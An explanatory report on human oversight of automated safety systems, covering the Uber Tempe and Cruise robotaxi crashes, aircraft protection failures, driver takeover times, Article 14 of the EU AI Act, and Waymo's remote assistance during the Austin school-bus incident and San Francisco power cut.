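On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, travelling at about 71 km/h under the control of Uber's experimental driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did:

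| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second |
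| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

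When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Suppose it had started braking then at 7 m/s², the hardest that its software allowed, with the 0.3-second delay from the earlier braking example. It would have hit her at about 43 km/h instead of 63. (This ignores another limit in the software, on how abruptly braking could build up.)

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably somewhat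 optimistic.

The operator was the only remaining layer that could have braked hard in time, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for not guarding against it.

In the equation, the crash counts as a missed demand, because no layer caused it by intervening. But Uber had reduced coverage to avoid accidents from needless braking, and relied on a person to intervene in the cases no longer covered.

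Uber's later changes suggest that it had better ways to deal with the conflict between the two systems before the crash. By December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies, agreed with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, and removed the delay. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking. The result is weak evidence for faster roads, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

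### A safe stop that was unsafe

Self-driving cars usually respond to serious trouble by seeking a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. The name is misleading because the risk need not be the lowest available. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

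On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, tried to reach such a condition with a woman trapped underneath it. The times below are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her:

- 2.9 seconds before: a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the woman at about 35 km/h as she stood in a crosswalk in San Francisco.
- 0.78 seconds before: she landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of the point where it would hit her.
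- 0.25 seconds before: the robotaxi commanded its brakes and steering to respond.
- 0 seconds: it hit her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel ran over her.
- 1.78 seconds after: it stopped.
- 1.83 seconds after: it set off again to pull over, dragging her along.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane may block traffic or cause another crash. But this choice depended on the robotaxi's estimate of what it had hit and where. The car's body had partly hidden the woman from its lidar, and the collision detector wrongly recorded a side impact. The car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, but a mapping error also contributed to its decision to move.

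The robotaxi never recognised that someone was underneath it, even though a side camera showed her legs throughout. It stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel, which her body had caused. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have driven on for up to 30 metres.

Most of these details come from Cruise (2024), a heavily redacted report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for the company, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024), but the report is still harsh about Cruise's management.

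Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman if it had commanded braking as soon as she landed in its lane, though a reasonable human driver probably could not have. It also concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and, unlike the robotaxi, would not have driven on without investigating.

### Making protective layers less dangerous

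Comparing the two sensors on the 737 MAX would have exposed the false data, because they differed by about 20 degrees or more on both accident flights and on the flight before the first crash. With only two sensors, a comparison may not show which one is wrong, so the simplest response is to switch the function off. This is reasonable for MCAS, which mattered only at unusually high angles, but much less reasonable for a monitor that a car needs on every street.

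Qantas 72 had three sensors, enough for two to outvote a faulty one. The weakness was in how the computers treated a unit just after detecting false data from it. Airbus has since redesigned this part of the software, and the ATSB is confident that the same type of accident will not happen again. This is good evidence that the repair works, but it does not show that the new software can handle every other pattern of false data.

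Designers can also limit a protector's authority (how much it can do), as they do with learned components. On the A330, the two functions could together move the elevators by only about 10 degrees during the first pitch-down. Both functions were restricted further near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds, while the computers would reject a unit whose spike lasted more than one second. The other function did not operate at low speed or with the landing gear down.

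Airbus later simulated false stall protection just above 500 feet, at typical approach speeds. The aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse than the injuries on flight 72.

Each MCAS activation lasted only about 10 seconds, but the system could activate again after every correction by the pilots. Limiting each intervention therefore gave little protection against a fault that persisted for the whole flight. Designers also need to limit the total effect, or make the system stop after a pilot has overruled it.

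Limiting a safety layer's authority also limits the accidents it can prevent. A layer that can move the elevators only slightly may be too weak to prevent a real stall, and one that waits two seconds before acting leaves less time to recover when the aircraft is near the ground.

The Cruise crash is a reason to give robotaxis several fallback actions. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change what they do after a collision, and told NHTSA that with the new software the robotaxi would have remained stationary. But remaining stationary is not always safe. Robotaxis that stalled during San Francisco's power cut blocked streets. The car has to choose between stopping and moving, possibly just after a collision has made its perception of its surroundings unreliable.

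Koopman argues that in a case like this the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, so a short wait might have been enough for staff to keep the car from moving.

Fallbacks also need testing in the conditions that trigger them, including the faults and confusion that come with those conditions. These conditions rarely occur in service. Cruise vehicles had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco crash, the first in which one injured a pedestrian, so Cruise could learn almost nothing from that driving about how the car would behave with an injured person underneath it.

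A realistic test of the 737 MAX would have started with a false sensor reading and let all the resulting alerts reach the pilots. The NTSB recommended that the US regulator require manufacturers to consider such combinations of alerts wherever they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

Realistic equipment can expose a flaw only if someone chooses the right test. After the Qantas accident, Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down using a simulation tool from the A330's original development. The tool could have exposed the flaw before the aircraft entered service if someone had tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

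## At what point can a human still intervene usefully?

A person can prevent an accident only if there is enough time for four things:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until recovery is impossible

For a car, recovery is impossible once the distance to an obstacle is shorter than the braking distance, unless the driver can steer around it. For a chemical reactor, it is impossible once emergency cooling would take effect too late.

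### The time test on a motorway and in a chemical plant

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) describes two crashes in 2024 involving Fords with BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, the Ford hit two stopped cars in roadworks, killing the drivers of both. Neither the Ford drivers nor the Fords' automatic systems braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

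The table uses the NTSB's sight distances and assumes braking at 6 m/s², as in the earlier examples. The last column shows what would have changed if the Philadelphia driver had kept to the speed limit.

| | San Antonio, 120 km/h | Philadelphia, 114 km/h | Philadelphia at the 72 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the obstacle before impact | 11.9 s | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Latest moment to start braking, before impact | 2.8 s | 2.6 s | 1.7 s |
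| Time left to notice, understand, decide and act | 9.1 s | 2.4 s | 6.2 s |

Nine seconds is plenty of time for an attentive driver to intervene, but the San Antonio driver was looking at the navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, and 2.4 seconds would have been little time to react even for someone sober. The driver may have had less time than that, because another car ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them.

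In a chemical plant, the same calculation is usually in minutes. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling. An alarm sounds at 80 °C, and above 110 °C the reaction produces heat faster than the emergency cooling can remove it. The temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, so it will reach 110 °C an hour after the alarm. The emergency cooling takes 10 minutes to work, so the operator has 50 minutes to start it. If the operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 15 to find the cause, 5 to decide what to do and 8 to reach the valve and open it, the response takes 30 minutes, which leaves 20 to spare.

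But many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the rate of heating doubles with every 10 °C, the reactor reaches 110 °C after about 25 minutes instead of 60. The operator then has 15 minutes for a job that takes 30. The trend on the screen looks reassuring for the first few minutes, when the operator most needs to act.

Power grid operators can intervene usefully until what they call the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*). When a power line carries too much current, it heats up and expands until automatic protection has to disconnect it. If that will happen in 20 minutes and starting another generator takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to choose that option. A faster action, such as discharging a battery, leaves more time to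 decide.

### Where a person can sit

The time available depends mostly on the position that designers give the person:

| Position | Time available | Information the person has | Failure to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | As long as the system can wait | The proposal and any explanation with it | Approval becomes a habit | Control room: an operator confirms each change to the grid that software recommends |
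| Watching continuously | From the first visible sign until recovery is impossible, often a few seconds | The scene, but not what the system has detected | Attention drifts, or trust delays the response | Road: a driver supervises BlueCruise |
| Answering when the system asks | The length of the warning | Very little at first | A slow or confused response, or no request at all | Cockpit: a resting pilot is called back |
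| Holding a stop control | Seconds on a road, minutes or hours in a plant | Alarms and instrument readings | The person stops the system too late, or stopping is itself dangerous | Control room: an operator shuts down a reactor |
| Deciding beforehand when and where the system may run | Days to years | Test results and records, but not the particular situation | Nobody thought of the hazard | Road: a manufacturer excludes roadworks |

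People who decide beforehand have the most time, but they know the least about the situation that will arise. A driver can see the situation as it happens but has the least time to respond.

### Watching a system that nearly always works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring automation is a poor job for a person. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation does it properly. They also leave the person the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. With little practice, the operator gradually loses the skill needed to do the task.

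Operators also need to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

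Bainbridge reported no experiment, but later ones support much of her argument. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies of how people detect hazards in brief clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could detect it with 80% accuracy after less than half a second. When only 1% did, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. As a learned driver improves, the person watching it encounters fewer hazards and may well become less effective. The lidar monitor in the CARLA experiments also lost coverage as the driver improved, though for a different reason.

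Making drivers look at the road does not ensure that they intervene in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports test-track experiments in which drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limitations, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

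These drivers had apparently noticed the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. Further analysis of the 76 drivers showed that only those with high trust in the automation crashed. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel. Expecting the car to brake is understandable after half an hour of faultless driving.

The 28% figure comes from one kind of surprise on a test track, so it is not an estimate for public roads. But it shows that a driver can pass every check on posture and gaze and still fail to intervene when needed.

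BlueCruise could not reliably check the driver's gaze. The NTSB calculates that the driver in the San Antonio crash looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. The camera system alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for about one second in total, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The system still rated him as attentive because every glance reset its timer.

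The second alert came about five seconds before he had to brake, which was probably enough time. But it only warned him about where he was looking. The Ford's emergency braking had not detected the stopped car, so nothing warned him about it.

In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen. NTSB investigators put a person in a similar car with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

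Both crashes are extreme cases, and one involved a drunk driver, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. But the NTSB found inattention or distraction due to overreliance in every one of its earlier investigations of such systems. It also cites studies in which ordinary drivers were more likely to do other things when the car was steering than when they steered themselves.

Loss of skill is harder to measure. Cindy Hendrikse surveyed air traffic controllers in several countries for her doctorate. She reported on allAfrica in 2026 that they described complacency, overreliance and fading manual skills, and said their workload rose when automation failed. These self-reports are weak evidence about performance, but the combination matches Bainbridge's prediction that the extra work arrives when people are least prepared for it.

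One alternative is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in when necessary, as emergency braking does. This keeps the driver in practice and aware of the situation, but it doesn't relieve them of the work of driving.

### Answering when the system asks

A car can also let its driver do something else until it reaches the limit of its operating domain and requests a takeover. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, measured from the request or the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

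Comparisons within the same experiments show what affects the time:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having had the eyes closed | +1.19 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sounds and vibrations rest on five studies or fewer. A slow takeover isn't always a bad one, since drivers who have more time check their mirrors and settle into position first, and a fast takeover may be a violent swerve.

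The second takeover was one second faster than the first, which suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers overstate how well people would do in real life, where a takeover may come after months without one. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and the averages excluded drivers who never reacted.

The slowest people matter more than the average for a safety layer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.6 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, as reaction times often do, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and about one in 125 would need more than 10.

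A seven-second warning, common in this research, would be too short for 5% of these drivers even to begin steering or braking. Extending the same curve to the slowest driver in 100,000 gives about 24 seconds, but the curve can't be relied on that far out because it excludes anyone who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from such extreme cases, and that their averages cannot show how long a warning must be for safety.

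In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, researchers recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than the takeover, since the driver still has to act after touching the controls. Drivers may take a very long warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. However, part of the prediction would come from cameras that judge the driver's attention, and BlueCruise's cameras misjudged it.

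A 10-second warning at 108 km/h also requires the car to detect a situation it cannot handle from 300 metres away. This is easy when the situation is the end of a mapped motorway section, but very hard when it is an object the car has not recognised. If a learned component misreads the scene with high confidence, the car issues no takeover request, so a driver who is reading has no reason to look up.

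Pilots often have more time to intervene than drivers, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed relying on this to let one pilot sleep during the cruise phase of long flights while the other stays in the cockpit. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that it is as safe with current cockpits. This does not prove that the idea is more dangerous, but in aviation the burden of proof lies with those who want the change.

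The sleeping pilot would be very slow to take over, because people are groggy after waking, often for a quarter of an hour or more, a condition known as sleep inertia. In an ancillary report for the study, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) examined how long sleep inertia lasts, as well as fatigue and boredom in the pilot who stays awake. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also raises workload, security and the chance that the only pilot awake falls ill. These are real problems, although IFALPA has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots. They also affect each other, because a tired pilot alone in the cockpit has nobody to catch a mistake.

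Pilots do not always have minutes to intervene during cruise, either. When the Qantas flight pitched down, people hit the ceiling within seconds, and a second pilot who was away resting could have done nothing to prevent it.

### How much credit an operator gets

In layer of protection analysis, a standard method for deciding whether a chemical plant has enough protection, engineers normally assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. This 90% coverage is far below what they claim for a good automatic shutdown system.

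Even this modest credit applies only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, the response is simple and written down, the operator has practised it, and there is enough time to carry it out. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 minutes for a simple action in the control room, and considerably more if the operator has to diagnose the fault or walk out into the plant. Two alarms that go to the same operator are normally credited only once, because an operator who is absent or confused may miss both.

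Nuclear designers are often stricter and assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes, so the automatic systems have to work without their help until then.

By these standards, the operator of the runaway reactor would get no credit, because the response takes 30 minutes and only 15 are available. Neither would a driver with a few seconds to respond. The supervising drivers in the experiments by Victor and colleagues avoided the obstacle 72% of the time, even though they were wide awake, on a test track, with their eyes on the road. Boeing, in assuming that pilots would promptly correct MCAS, also relied on people far more than a chemical plant normally would.

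An operator who succeeds nine times in ten still adds useful protection. If an automatic monitor misses one demand in 100 and the operator catches 90% of those, only one demand in 1,000 is missed by both, provided that they don't rely on the same faulty sensor. But the 90% figure applies to a known alarm with a rehearsed response, so it can't be used to estimate how often operators would catch unforeseen failures, which may trigger no alarm.

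### When adding a person makes things worse

Requiring a person to approve every action can easily increase the number of mistakes, even though it seems the safest arrangement because nothing happens without consent. Suppose a learned controller proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of those errors but also overrules 1% of the 99,900 correct actions. The review removes 80 mistakes and adds 999. To break even, the reviewer could overrule at most about one correct action in 1,250.

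This treats all mistakes as equally serious. Preventing 80 collisions may justify 999 mistaken interventions if each one only delays a train by a minute, but probably doesn't if each one makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. But in classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Adding a person tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, probably because such people could tell when to trust it.

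Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way and approve everything. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. It also points out that machines can make decisions faster than people can review them. The reviewer may then do little except take the blame, a role the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about people employed to tick a box in an effectively automatic process. They accept that human approval can work, but want designers to show that it works in their particular system.

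Defenders of human intervention reply that these experiments mostly use routine questions with known answers, whereas people are kept in the system to handle situations that no rule covers. The San Antonio crash offers some support for this view. The Ford's automatic systems did not detect the stopped car, but a woman driving ahead of the Ford came upon it suddenly, changed lanes and avoided it. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver ahead of the Ford also avoided the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides.

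Humans can intervene more usefully in control rooms, because they have time to think. Mussi and colleagues describe power grid engineers who try out solutions in a simulator as well as following established procedures, and who have to deal with storms, fires, protests and accidents. Software may have no information about a protest blocking a maintenance crew, but an engineer can phone the crew.

It is hard to measure how well people handle novel situations. An experimenter has to think of such a situation before testing anyone on it, and when an operator deals with something strange, there is often no accident and no report. The reply is convincing where people have time to act and information that the automation lacks, but it is much weaker for a driver with 2.4 seconds, however inventive.

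This is a reason to reserve human approval for decisions that are slow, unusual and hard to reverse. For fast and frequent actions, people are more useful if they set the limits in advance.

### Deciding beforehand

Some systems work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers can set limits on them only when they design them. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the pumps that inject fuel into an engine, where engineers define and enforce the limits in the design. Railways are considering a similar approach to rescheduling trains, which is a slower task. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated systems that make and carry out rescheduling decisions, while supervisors review the results and adjust the priorities and delay thresholds.

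BlueCruise shows how much such decisions matter. Ford let drivers go hands-free in roadworks with reduced speed limits, set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and switch off automatic emergency braking. The NTSB has recommended that Ford restrict speeding and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also wants the US government to issue guidelines on maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

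In the Philadelphia case, keeping to the speed limit would have given the driver 6.2 seconds to respond instead of 2.4. It would also have made the automatic warning and braking systems more likely to help. A lower speed also helps with unforeseen hazards, whereas excluding roadworks would not have helped in San Antonio, where a car had stopped on an ordinary stretch of motorway.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

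European law makes human oversight a requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Act says that providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
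- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or overrule or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the law doesn't require a person to approve every action.

It applies directly to AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water, or in managing road traffic. The Act leaves cars and aircraft under their own approval laws, but requires the European Commission to take Article 14 into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

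The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for systems like those in the power grid and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a grid operator therefore depends on whether that postponement is in force.

Some of its demands fit the evidence better than others. It is easy to tell people about a system's limits and warn them against overreliance, but over a quarter of drivers still crashed after Victor and colleagues explicitly instructed them about both the limits and their own responsibility. Detecting abnormal behaviour is realistic for an engineer who can run a simulation, but much less so for someone watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

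The power to overrule a system helps only while a decision can still change the outcome. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for intervening and no minimum success rate. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that human oversight works, and they cite a warning that it could become an "empty procedural shell".

Some systems have no safe state to stop in when someone presses the stop button. Software that balances a power grid, for example, can be switched off safely only if a simpler controller takes over or staff can still balance the grid by hand. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the grid, training should include regular practice with the software switched off.

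A grid company could test whether its operators can intervene in time by introducing faults without warning in a training simulator. It could record how long each operator takes to notice, understand, decide and act, then compare the slowest times, not the average, with the time available before it is too late to decide.

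## How well has remote human help worked for driverless cars?

A driver who has to take over on a motorway may have only a few seconds, but a remote assistant can have much longer because a driverless car can stop and wait. Robotaxis are the best-documented current test of human help given only when the system requests it, because senators, regulators and accident investigators have all pressed the companies to explain what their remote staff do.

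### How a Waymo car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the company's process in his letter of 17 February:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle across its lane, and sends a question.
2. The question goes to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of question.
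3. The agent sends back a piece of information or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the advice against current conditions, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a general pool and takes the next question from any car.

A remote agent's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the problem before it arrives. Agents never steer or brake. In one of McNamara's examples, an agent suggested a route and the car waited until a cyclist had passed. A specialist team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), but as of February it had done so only in training.

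According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible because nobody watches the cars continuously. That avoids the drifting attention that Bainbridge described, but it also means the agents cannot help with dangers the car has not recognised. McNamara states that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions.

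Remote staff can help after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) but still hit a student, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane, and that an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision even if no agent has confirmed it. Koopman had argued after the Cruise crash that a car should need approval from remote staff before moving after a collision.

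### What the other companies disclosed

The other companies described similar arrangements, with a few differences. Tesla's remote staff may drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they cannot keep up. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

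*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises all seven companies for refusing to reveal how often their vehicles receive human help. It also criticises Waymo for being the only one with remote staff overseas. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Average one-way signal delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies, and no federal standard defines an acceptable delay.

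The complaint about delays is the weakest because a quarter-second delay matters a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but very little to someone answering a question for a stopped car.

Waymo's secrecy about requests for help is a more serious problem. McNamara treats the raw number of requests as a trade secret and called it immaterial to judging the cars' performance, partly because the cars resolve most requests unaided. But without that number and the number of wrong answers, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its agents give bad advice. To judge whether staff can cope with an emergency, a regulator would need data on the busiest minutes and the slowest answers, not just an average.

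### A correct stop and a wrong answer

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

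- The Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
- Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
- The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
- An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

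There was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as correctness, which might encourage hasty answers, but there is no published evidence that this contributed to the error.

In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw.

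The agent had enough time, because the car had stopped and could have kept waiting. The car was right to stop, but the agent's intervention set it moving again. If the car had hit a child, the supervisory layer would have caused the accident.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but his report cites Austin as a reason for doubt. The assurance is plausible for physical hazards, since a car can reject a path that crosses a cyclist's if its own sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car had requested help with the same thing it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

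Because a wrong "no" to this question may kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only delays the passengers briefly, Waymo could make its cars stay put unless two agents separately answer "no". But two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, and each such question would take twice as much staff time.

Waymo had issued a recall a month earlier to correct how its cars behave around school buses. The Austin incident is one of a series, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

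### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

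The company gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, in Waymo (2026):

- From noon, some signals were out, but for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them.
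- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to get the cars off the streets.

Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about 4:55 p.m., and darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret, but that is a guess.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. The 96% is hard to interpret because Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

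The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### How a queue gets out of hand

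A simple example shows how this can happen. The rates are invented, because Waymo does not publish the real ones.

Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one question every 30 minutes of driving, the agents receive about 100 a minute. Around 50 agents are then busy at any moment, and a car almost never has to wait for a free one.

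Now suppose something makes every car send a question after only five minutes of driving. The fleet sends 600 questions a minute, 460 more than the agents can answer. After a little over five minutes, half the fleet is standing still. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing once only 700 cars are still driving, because they send 140 questions a minute, which the agents can answer. The other 2,300 cars each wait about 16 minutes (2,300 ÷ 140).

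The table adds a case in which only 800 of the cars are in a city with a power cut, and all cities share the same agents. The last two rows show the level at which the queue settles.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut in one city | Power cut in every city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between questions | 30 min | 5 min for 800 cars, 30 min for the rest | 5 min |
| Questions per minute at the start | 100 | 233 | 600 |
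| Time until the answer arrives | 30 s | 5 min | 16 min |
| Cars waiting at any moment | 50 | 740 | 2,300 |

The middle case is closest to what happened in San Francisco. In the example, about 330 of the waiting cars are in cities where the traffic lights work. McNamara's letter describes a general pool of agents, so a real power cut might also delay cars in other cities, but Waymo has not published how it ranks requests or whether it reserves agents for particular cities.

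Even with 140 agents instead of 70, a power cut in every city would leave 1,600 cars waiting. Keeping up would take 300 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo plans its staffing from past help requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works well when cars need help independently of one another, because random variation in requests largely cancels out across thousands of cars. But staffing planned this way fails when one event makes many cars need help at once.

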